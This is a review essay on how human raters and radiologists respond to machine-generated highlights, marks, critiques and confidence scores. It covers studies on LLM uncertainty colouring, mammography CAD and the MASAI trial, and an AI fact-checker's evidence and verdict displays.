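Low token probability should be a better warning for a measurement, such as a car's length, than for a variable name, because a measurement has only one correct value. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 online workers to choose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using a search tool built on the language model GPT-3. The tool coloured a measurement red if the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. One group saw both colours, another saw only the red, and a third saw plain text.

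The first two comparisons were easy for the tool, and all three groups did well. In the third, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement, which the colouring marked in red. Only 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The improvement came mainly from useful follow-up questions. Among people who asked for the whole comparison at once and got a wrong answer, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up, compared with only 2 of the 19 who saw plain text.

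The experiment's design made the colours unusually helpful. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first in the third comparison. The errors therefore mostly appeared in red, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. A rater who asks the same model again about a doubtful claim has no such assurance. The experiment had no comparison built around a wrong figure marked green, so it can't show whether green marks lead people to skip checks they need. Even with these advantages, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

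Colours helped less when people corrected speech transcripts, where the marks were much less accurate. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) had 36 German speakers correct three transcripts while the audio played once. The share of words the software underlined depended on the confidence threshold. Participants removed 47% of the errors when it underlined no words, 48% when it underlined about 4%, and 45% when it underlined 13–21%.

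When the researchers tested the same transcription model on a larger set of recordings, about half of the words it would have marked were wrong, and nearly half of the errors would have gone unmarked. These results assume the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody would know in advance. Participants were more likely to change underlined words than other words when underlines were sparse, but the difference was not clear when underlines were frequent. The live audio left them little time to think about any word, so the marks might be more useful to a rater who can stop and check.

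In an earlier study described by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) in *When Should I Trust This?*, uncertainty highlights reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject correct answers more often. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports that people who saw uncertainty highlighted were less likely to adopt an AI's numerical estimate almost unchanged. It also includes a test of the highlights on law-school admission questions and a warning that results from one task may not carry over to another.

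Highlights on supporting evidence, by contrast, seem to make people more trusting. *HoT* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, some with the facts they relied on highlighted. The highlights saved about 15 seconds per answer but tended to make people believe the answer was right. The paper still estimates a gain in accuracy over whole datasets, which is possible if most of the answers are correct. In a critique interface, the cases of interest are mostly wrong answers, where a colour that signals support could do harm.

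### Trust and preference

Asking people what they think of a display is easier than testing whether it helps them find errors. For *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), Do, Dugan and colleagues asked 104 employees of a technology company to rate ways of showing factuality scores, which estimate how well each part of an answer agrees with a source document. Everyone saw the same answer about Beyoncé's films, about half of it wrong, beside a Wikipedia paragraph they were to treat as correct.

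One display coloured the whole answer on a scale from red to green. Another coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5, and a third gave every part a number and a coloured underline. Participants rated a phrase-by-phrase and a word-by-word version of each display.

| | Trust in the AI, out of 7 | Ease of checking, out of 7 | Preference, 0–3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No marks | 2.6 | 4.3 | 0.7–0.8 |
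| Every phrase coloured | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Only low-scoring phrases coloured | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| A number on every phrase | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Every word coloured | 3.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Only low-scoring words coloured | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| A number on every word | 3.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Participants ranked the phrase and word versions separately, so the preference scores can be compared only within each set of three. When asked directly, 53% preferred phrases and 27% preferred words.

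All six displays raised trust. Colouring every phrase, every word, or only low-scoring words also made checking feel significantly easier than with the plain answer, but the two versions with numbers did not. Do and colleagues recommend colouring every phrase, which participants ranked first, but the six displays did not differ statistically significantly in trust or ease. The researchers did not measure whether anyone found more errors. They wrote the answer and its scores by hand, so the colours were always right, and participants always saw the plain version first.

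It is unclear whether the rise in trust was a good result, because participants were rating a system that had produced a half-wrong answer. They may have given it credit for exposing its own mistakes, or they may have found the colours reassuring. The 17 people who had at first judged the answer fairly accurate trusted the system less after seeing the scores, which suggests that the colours alerted them to errors. The other 87, who had been more sceptical, trusted it more.

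Ratings in Spatharioti and colleagues' study differed even less. People rated the reliability of the search results 4.1 out of 5 with plain text, 4.0 with both colours and 3.8 with red alone. None of these differences was significant, even though the colours had doubled the share of correct choices.

The programmers Vasconcelos and colleagues interviewed had different preferences from Do and colleagues' participants. They wanted marks only on likely problems, and almost all rejected exact percentages as distracting and hard to interpret. Several liked darker and lighter shades for deciding what to read first. Length may explain some of the disagreement, since a program may be harder to read than a sentence when all of it is coloured.

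Colours also need an explanation, because a shade of orange is at least as ambiguous as a percentage. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about confidence scores for whole answers, the interviewees variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or the share that came from the cited source.

### Highlights and a ranked list

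Vasconcelos, Spatharioti, Do and their colleagues all put their marks in the text, so their results don't show whether a list would have worked better. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. Eighteen people each checked two long AI-written texts, such as biographies or explanations of scientific ideas. They could check only five statements in each text and then had to write a note for a teammate.

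For one text, every sentence had a label showing its estimated support as low, medium or high. For the other, participants used U-Lens, which highlighted narrower passages and listed them beside the text, most doubtful first. Selecting an entry opened a card with a reason for doubt and a suggested way to check the claim. The same statistical model produced the word and sentence scores in both conditions.

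Participants took 22 minutes with U-Lens and 29 with the labels. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.1 of their five checks on statements with no error, compared with 1.8 with the labels. Their verdicts on the statements they checked were correct 73% of the time with U-Lens and 63% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most participants said they used the list, its scores and the highlights to decide where to start. But U-Lens also kept the inline highlights, made them more precise, and added reasons and advice, so the list may explain only part of the benefit. Eight participants complained that the cards were too long or repetitive.

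One argument for lists is that detectors are poor at marking where a doubtful passage starts and ends. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) examines a detector based on GPT-5-mini that marks unsupported passages. When its marks were too long, they were on average 23 words longer than the human ones, and when they were too short, they were 31 words shorter. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that current models can detect made-up content to some extent but remain limited at locating it. The reader has to search for the error inside a highlight that runs 23 words too long. A list entry that names the error would spare them the search, provided the critic can name it.

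### Text without highlights

Participants in two of these studies described reading the unmarked text less carefully. One programmer in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Six of the 18 people who used U-Lens worried that it had narrowed their attention or broken up their reading, and one said they would never check a sentence it had not marked. But another spent extra time looking for problems the system had missed.

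The programmers' edits don't clearly confirm the worry that highlights make people neglect unhighlighted code. Programmers who saw the edit model's highlights edited 13% of the unhighlighted tokens, while those without any highlights edited 21% of all tokens. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 21% includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have highlighted. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that excluding those tokens would lower the 21% to about 13% as well. Edits are also an incomplete measure of reading, since someone can read a line carefully and leave it unchanged.

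The base 7 program is a small direct test because it had a second flaw that no highlight marked. Deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass the automatic tests, but the code still lacked a rule for one special case. Three of the nine programmers with the edit model's highlights submitted it in that state, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. These numbers are too small to show a difference. The three with the edit model's highlights submitted sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes against 7.5 for the two without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of over-reliance.

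### Flaws that have no span

Neither method could have highlighted the missing rule in the base 7 program, because there was no text to mark. Other flaws do appear in the text, but they cover too many words or involve words in two distant places. The following comparison uses variations on the Danube answer and is reasoned from what each layout can display, not from test results.

| Flaw | Example | Inline highlight | List entry |
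| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local error | The answer names Prague | Marks the exact word | Names the error, but the rater has to find the word |
| Omission | The answer leaves out Bratislava | Has nothing to mark | Names the missing city |
| Contradiction | The answer promises four capitals and names three | Needs two marks and a link between them | Puts both statements in one sentence |
| Structural fault | The answer describes the river's whole course and never lists the capitals | Would colour nearly everything | Describes the fault once |

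For local errors, highlighting should save time because the rater doesn't have to look back and forth between a list and the text. A list is probably less slow to use if its entries link to the text, as they did in one of OpenAI's tests on summaries.

Designers can also mark where something is missing from the text, as the "[missing]" marker does in translation. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose putting marks in the margin beside lines where code is probably missing, or showing suggested code there in faint text. Both ideas suit a missing step in a program better than a missing warning in a medical answer, which may not belong at any particular point.

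Contradictions are harder to mark inline than the table suggests, because the reader has to connect two passages that may each look fine. While developing U-Lens, Mei and colleagues watched people look for doubtful passages without it, and one participant wondered how a text could say that something was observed in 1054 and first detected in 1968. Marking either date alone would lead a reader to look it up, but the problem is that the two statements seem to conflict. U-Lens therefore has a separate kind of flag for tensions within or between sentences, though it still highlights one continuous passage that contains both parts.

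Neither layout helps if the system never detects the omission. Speech recognition software assigns a confidence score to each word it writes, so omitted words get no score. Kuhn and colleagues had to exclude 7,489 such words from their analysis. The same limit applies to any tool that colours text by token probability. Critics that write in sentences can mention what is missing, but they often overlook it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an "omission blindness" in AI judges of clinical notes. Listing omissions would probably require a separate check, such as comparing the answer with everything the question asked for.

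## Computer marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether each place needs further tests. American regulators approved it in 1998. Its use grew quickly after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

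The software looks for masses and for microcalcifications, which are tiny deposits of calcium. It rates how suspicious each region is and marks those above a threshold. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) describes the traditional arrangement, in which the radiologist first reads the images without marks and then turns the marks on to check for anything overlooked. The radiologist is not supposed to drop a finding because the software didn't mark it.

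Radiologists call the share of cancers found "sensitivity", which is recall as defined earlier. They use "recall" to mean calling a woman back for more tests.

### Why nearly all marks are false

Few of the women screened have cancer. Lehman and colleagues counted 3,159 cancers in 625,625 examinations, or about five per 1,000. A full examination usually has four images, two of each breast. Samulski and colleagues write that clinics often set mass-detection software to a level near 0.5 false marks per image. If such software marks 90% of cancers, once each, the result for 1,000 women is:

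true marks = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

false marks = 1,000 × 4 × 0.5 = 2,000

precision = 4.5 ÷ 2,004.5 = 0.2%

Only one mark in about 445 points to a cancer. Raising recall to 100% would barely change this, because there are only five cancers to mark. For half the marks to be right, the rate of false marks would have to fall from one in every two images to one in roughly 900.

In an experiment, a much larger share of the same software's marks would be right. If one woman in three had cancer, as in the images Samulski and colleagues used, the share would be 13%.

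Even the 0.2% overstates how useful the marks are, since many true marks point to cancers that the radiologist has already seen. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, on the most optimistic estimate, CAD leads to one additional cancer found per 1,000 women, and the radiologist has to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

The mere presence of a mark is also uninformative. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 73 of 89 cases without cancer. The other 31 cases were early images of women whose cancers were found only after a screening had found nothing. When they saw the marks, nineteen radiologists identified 42.1% of these cancers, up from 32.2% without them, but they also called back 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

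If those changes held in ordinary screening, where there are about 200 healthy women for every woman with cancer, each extra cancer found would come with about 140 extra false alarms. The true figure is probably lower, because radiologists call back far fewer healthy women in practice than they did in this experiment.

### Cancers with and without a mark

Marks can be poor because they miss cancers or because too many of them are false. Zheng and colleagues (2001) varied these two faults separately in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*. Their marks, called cues, covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2 false cues per image. These combinations made four displays, and a fifth had no cues. Poller, Zheng and colleagues used the same five displays in a companion experiment, in which one reader searched only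 the uncued areas of 120 mammograms containing 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications.

Radiologists detected abnormalities better with the most accurate cues than with none. Their performance fell as the cues became less accurate, and poor cues also led them to miss more abnormalities in the uncued areas. But the images contained so many abnormalities that even the worst cues were right much more often than marks in real screening, so the experiment can't show how people respond after hundreds of false marks in a row.

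Stephen Taplin and colleagues later found a similar effect with 341 mammograms. Patient Care Online reported that when the software left a visible lesion unmarked, doctors were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without it. Taplin suggested that they may have deferred to the software. Radiologists are supposed to read the mammogram before seeing the marks and never drop a finding because it is unmarked, but this rule does not fully prevent the problem. They may read less carefully knowing that the marks will follow, or lose confidence in a doubtful finding when the software doesn't mark it.

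Readers also call back women with marked mammograms more often. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found this both in 315 cases with cancer and in 861 without. Among the women without cancer, readers were more likely to act on larger marks. Some of the difference in call-backs would exist even if readers saw no marks, because the software marks many of the same shadows that readers find suspicious.

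### Marks in American clinics

Two large studies evaluated CAD in everyday use. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined over 429,000 mammograms, including those from seven clinics that introduced CAD during the study. They concluded that CAD led to more false alarms and biopsies and lower overall accuracy, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms read between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it.

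| | Cancers found, without CAD | Cancers found, with CAD | Healthy women called back, without CAD | Healthy women called back, with CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fenton and colleagues, before and after CAD | 80.4% | 84.0% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3% | 85.3% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Lehman and colleagues, radiologists who worked both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

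Fenton and colleagues found a statistically significant increase in false alarms, but the increase in cancers found was not significant. Biopsies rose by 19.7%. Lehman and colleagues found almost no difference in false alarms, and radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss nearly every mark, which would prevent both the false alarms and the benefit.

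The last row of the table is the most worrying, because it compares the same 107 radiologists with and without CAD. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, since half of them used CAD for at least 93% of their readings, and many of the readings without it came from other clinics, which may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

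CAD did help find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue. The rate was 1.2 cases per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.9 without it. This fits what Samulski and colleagues reported as the common view among radiologists, that the software was good at detecting microcalcifications but made too many false marks for masses.

Both studies concern software from before 2010, and much of the software in Fenton and colleagues' study was applied to film. They therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy of current systems, but they are still useful evidence of how professionals behave when a display shows them thousands of false flags for each one that would change a decision.

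### Marks shown on request

Earlier research had found that radiologists often look at a cancer and wrongly judge it harmless, and that they still dismiss many cancers when CAD marks them. Samulski and colleagues therefore thought the traditional design addressed the wrong mistake, because it assumes that radiologists overlook cancers and will act once a mark points to them.

The researchers therefore built a workstation that hides all marks at first. When a reader clicks on a place that looks suspicious, the workstation checks whether the software has found anything there. If it has, the region's outline appears, coloured from yellow to red, with a score for how likely it is to be malignant. Marks elsewhere stay hidden, and the reader can't display them all at once.

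Four screening radiologists and five other people trained to read mammograms each read 120 cases twice, with and without this system. Forty cases contained a mass that the original screening had missed. Because readers would see only the marks they asked for, the researchers allowed two false marks per image, four times the usual number.

To compare readers fairly, Samulski and colleagues measured the share of cancers each reader correctly located, averaged over the range in which the reader called back 0 to 10% of healthy cases.

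| | Without CAD | Marks on request | Scores combined by formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Other readers | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The average improvement was statistically significant, but it came mostly from readers who were not radiologists. One of the four radiologists did worse with the system, falling from 30.2% to 25.7%. Average reading time was almost unchanged, at 86 seconds per case compared with 85.

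In the last column, readers didn't see the software's output. Instead, the researchers averaged the scores readers gave their own findings with the software's scores for the same places. This improved the radiologists' results more than having them use the software's scores themselves, although with four radiologists the difference may be chance. A developer could do the same with text by asking raters how serious each flaw is and then combining their answers with a critic's score.

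Readers never opened half of the 546 false marks and, on average, 5 of the 41 true marks. Based on the published counts, about 11% of the marks they saw were right, compared with 7% of all marks. Hiding marks until the reader clicked therefore made the visible marks only slightly more precise. The larger benefit probably came from showing a score while the reader was deciding whether a shadow was cancer.

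That experiment did not test traditional marks, which appear after readers have recorded their own findings. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared them with marks on request. Nine radiologists and three trainees read 200 examinations twice, once with each kind of mark. The researchers used a similar measure, covering false-alarm rates up to 20%, on which 1 would mean that readers located every cancer. The average score was 0.57 without help and 0.62 with marks on request, while traditional marks left it unchanged.

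This study does compare formats, but the two displays differed in several ways. The on-request system showed marks during the reading, hid those the reader didn't ask for, and attached suspicion scores. The scores alone might have produced much of the improvement. Samulski and colleagues similarly suggest that varying the size of the marks may have contributed to the positive results of *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial that compared one reader using CAD with two readers. The size of each mark in that trial represented the computed likelihood of cancer.

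### Routing and marks in the MASAI trial

More recent software also scores the whole examination, and a clinic can use that score to decide how many people read it. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the score changed the work:

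| Risk score | Readers | Marks available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | One | No |
| 8–9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

The developers calibrated the score so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level, so roughly three in ten would have marks. In the trial, 7.2% of examinations scored 10. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks were hidden until they switched them on at the end of the reading. Each mark had its own score from 1 to 98. For the top 1% of examinations, radiologists had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously false.

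Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | Two readers, no AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
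| Women without cancer called back | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The claim of "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* rests on this rate, so it is less certain than the increase in cancers found. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and it did.

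AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the increase in the share found (last row) comes from cancers that would not have appeared as interval cancers within the follow-up period. Some of these may have been caught years early, which would be a large benefit, but others might never have caused harm.

Routing explains nearly all of the saved work, because one radiologist instead of two read most of the examinations. It can't by itself explain the additional cancers found, because no examination in the AI group was due to have more readers than under standard screening. The increase must have come from the risk scores, the marks, the instruction about the top 1%, closer attention from radiologists with less to read, or some combination of these.

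Hernström and colleagues intended the risk scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk examinations and less inclined to call women back from low-risk ones, and the marks to stop them overlooking something. The trial had no group with only scores or only marks, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found only 4–5% more cancers with AI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI may have done better because radiologists had the AI's information while reading, but the software was also different.

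The radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%, despite the instruction, so they did not simply follow the AI. Developers of fact-checking systems can also use an AI's confidence to route statements, but a threshold that works for one task may not work for another.

### From mammograms to text

Rare flaws cause the same problem in text. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. If 30% of an assistant's answers are flawed, 77% of the flagged answers will be flawed. If the assistant improves until only 1% are flawed and the critic stays the same, that figure falls to 7%. A critic tested on a set full of planted errors can therefore seem far more trustworthy than it will be when raters use it.

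Warning raters about this may not be enough. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, people without medical training searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. The conditions differed in how accurate the detection software was and whether participants knew its accuracy. More transparency made their decisions worse. Radiologists or professional raters might make better use of such information.

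Raters of text could not handle as many false flags as radiologists do. A trained radiologist can often dismiss a false mark quickly, but a rater may have to read the documentation of an unfamiliar library to dismiss a false critique of a program. Critiques, unlike marks, also give reasons, and a plausible but wrong reason can persuade a rater to give a correct answer a lower score. None of these mammography studies tested that risk.

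Mammogram readers and text raters also make different decisions. One cancer is enough to call a woman back, and a second rarely changes that decision. Of the 338 cases of cancer found in MASAI's AI group, eight were in both breasts. A cap on the number of marks is therefore easier to justify for mammograms than for text. *Computer-aided detection schemes* (Zheng, Leader and colleagues, 2004) tried such a cap on 500 cases. A text answer may have ten flaws, and the rater has to decide how much each one should lower its score, which a suspicion score doesn't show.

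Showing critiques on request would be easy to try with text. A rater could click on a doubtful sentence to see any critique of it. This should work best where raters notice the right passages but misjudge them, as Samulski and colleagues' readers mostly did. It would help less with the bugs that OpenAI's contractors missed, which the researchers attributed first to short reviews. A rater also can't click on something the text omits. To catch overlooked cancers, Samulski and colleagues suggest revealing the most suspicious unopened marks once the reader has finished. Similarly, a rater could see the strongest unopened critiques after giving a first judgment.

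## Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence in fact-checking

A mark on a mammogram gives only a location and sometimes a score, but a developer can show raters an AI fact-checker's searches, the passages it found, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. In a talk in July 2024, before her team at Google DeepMind had results to share, Bridgers pointed out that some ways of presenting this material might be more helpful but also more leading. Jain and colleagues tested this in the team's experiments by showing different parts of a single fact-checking assistant's reports to separate groups of raters.

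The assistant gives a verdict on every sentence it checks, marking some as "accurate" as well as flagging others as "inaccurate". A rater who trusts a wrong verdict may therefore approve a false sentence or reject a true one. The published results separate right verdicts from wrong ones but do not distinguish between these two mistakes.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Raters saw a user's question, Gemini's answer and one sentence from that answer to check. In the paper's sample item, the user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Raters could search the web before choosing a label such as "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported" or "disputed". The researchers counted every label except "accurate" as "inaccurate". They compared the raters' judgments with reference labels, each of which was the majority view of three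 people trained in fact-checking.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims. For a sentence about strawberries as a good source of vitamin C, these are that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day.
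2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim. Each search returns about five results with short extracts.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations from the extracts and numbers them as evidence.
4. It explains, with references to the evidence, whether each claim is accurate.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

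A program checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word. This ruled out invented quotations, but the source could still be unreliable or irrelevant, and the display warned raters about that.

Of the 50 runs behind each confidence score, an average of 33 passed the format check. If 20 of these 33 found the sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 61%. The score can't fall below 50%, because there were only two verdicts. Raters saw only the report that a reward model scored highest among those with the majority verdict. In this example, they would read a good case for "accurate" and nothing from the 13 runs that found the sentence inaccurate.

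### The sentences left to people

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI matched the reference labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority vote of several raters. But the AI was less accurate when its confidence was low, and people's accuracy fell less on the same sentences. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and left the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. Combining the two raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

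This is routing by score, as in the MASAI mammography trial, but in MASAI a radiologist still read every examination. Here nobody checks the AI's confident verdicts, so even perfect raters could not correct the mistakes among them. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences that people would never see. If raters had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, combined accuracy would have been 93.5%.

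### Ten groups of raters

The researchers compared the formats in ten groups with an average of 72 people each. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine saw a selection from the assistant's report in a box above the sentence. Everyone rated sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, and the main results cover the 280 sentences on which it was 62% or lower.

In the table, "higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from unassisted raters. The groups that saw quoted evidence also had the search results.

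| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence, reasoning | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning, confidence | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
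| Verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict, confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% (higher) | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict, confidence | No clear change | 84% (higher) | Lower |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

One chart caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, and only the second figure fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.

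Quoted evidence was the only display that significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. It raised accuracy by eight percentage points when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. Raters took longest with search results alone, which barely improved their accuracy. This suggests that the useful part of the AI's work was choosing the quotations.

The statistical support for this ranking is modest. The difference between evidence and no assistance had a p-value of 0.023. Across nine independent comparisons of displays that had no effect, at least one would have a p-value this low about a fifth of the time. Evidence also did significantly better than the verdict with confidence and the two opposing reports, but not significantly better than the other six displays, including plain search results.

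The sentences "where the AI was wrong" are those where its final verdict was wrong, but raters in the evidence group never saw that verdict. The assistant may have found good quotations and drawn the wrong conclusion from them, in which case the evidence would still help. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified sentences this way and did not check whether each quotation or step of reasoning was sound.

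The fuller reports helped raters considerably where the AI was right and hurt them considerably where it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time where the AI was right. Their overall score of 69.8% implies that they were right only about 45% of the time where the AI was wrong, while unassisted raters were right on 61.5% of those sentences. Across all 280 sentences, the reports added about 25 correct judgments where the AI was right and removed about 18 where it was wrong.

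The raters were warned in the introduction that the assistant was still learning and made mistakes, again at the top of the box, and beside each verdict with the words "could be incorrect". *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports a similar result from a study in which people classified news articles before and after seeing an AI's label. Where that label was entirely wrong, their agreement with the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%, although the AI's help generally made them more confident.

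Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus equal to an hour's pay for raters who got at least 80% of their judgments right. With the bonus, unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters. The advantage of evidence shrank to 3.5 percentage points (72.4% compared with 68.9%) and was no longer statistically significant.

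All nine displays made raters slower. Any saving in labour came from the routing, which left people with only 15% of the sentences.

### Verdicts, scores and opposing reports

A verdict alone raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not significantly lower it when the AI was wrong. The loss was significant when a confidence score accompanied the verdict, but this is weak evidence that the score caused over-reliance, because the two results may hardly differ. In the researchers' regression, the estimated loss with a verdict and a score was 0.356 log-odds. The largest estimate among the three displays with no significant loss (the verdict alone, evidence with reasoning, and evidence with reasoning and a score) was nearly the same, at 0.343.

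Adding a score to the full report had, if anything, the opposite effect. Where the AI was right, accuracy was 84% with the score and 86% without it, and the estimated loss where the AI was wrong was slightly smaller with the score. The experiment does not clearly show whether a score beside a verdict makes raters more trusting or more careful.

This round was also a poor test of whether confidence scores help raters. Raters saw each score as a word and a percentage, such as "low (65%)", with an explanation that the percentage was roughly the chance that the assistant's verdict was right. But the round included only sentences with scores between 50% and 75%, and the 280 sentences in the main results had scores of 62% at most. Scores that vary so little can't do much to help raters tell right verdicts from wrong ones. At best, they could have made raters wary of all the verdicts.

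The group with opposing reports saw one full report arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not, with no scores. Its accuracy, 64.9%, was the lowest of the ten groups but not significantly below that of unassisted raters. Seeing both sides seemed to prevent the over-reliance that a single full report caused. But the reports did not help these raters where the AI was right, so the raters may have ignored them. Together, the two reports were twice as long as the next longest display. The researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides, and they think the method could work much better than it did here.

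### When the AI is usually right

Evidence came out ahead on sentences where the AI was wrong two times in five. A more accurate AI could change the order. Suppose the AI is right on a share p of the sentences and raters respond to right and wrong verdicts as they did in the experiment. Their accuracy in per cent would then be:

with evidence = 79.3 × p + 64 × (1 − p)

with evidence, reasoning and verdict = 86 × p + 45 × (1 − p)

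When the AI is right 60.5% of the time (p = 0.605), the formulas give roughly the observed 73.3% for evidence and 69.8% for the fuller report. The two displays tie when the AI is right about 74% of the time, and the fuller report does better above that. On the sentences above the confidence threshold, where the AI was right about 92% of the time, the formulas give 83% for the fuller report and 78% for evidence.

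However, accepting the AI's verdict without any rater would give 92% accuracy on those sentences. By this calculation, the fuller report is the best choice only when the AI is right between about 74% and 76% of the time. Showing raters the evidence alone is better when the AI is less accurate than that, and using the AI without a rater is better when it is more accurate. A developer who needs a person to judge every item might still prefer the fuller report.

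The assumption that raters would respond the same way to easier sentences is doubtful, but a later round of the study, in which raters judged sentences at all confidence levels, supports the general pattern. When the AI was more confident, raters did better with some of the fuller displays than with evidence, and the AI alone did better still. Showing evidence for the sentences the AI was least confident about and the full report for the middle range did not improve the combined result.

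It is also uncertain whether the advantage of evidence carries over to other kinds of critique. A factual claim usually has a source that the AI can quote. For a bug in a program, the nearest equivalent might be a failing test. A complaint that an answer is badly organised or too blunt has no such outside evidence, so the critic can offer only its reasoning.

### Practised raters

The later round used the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience with this task and similar ones from other teams. An average of 471 people in each of four conditions judged sentences from the full set.

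| Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences | Earlier round | Later round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Quoted evidence | 73.3% | No clear change from no assistance |
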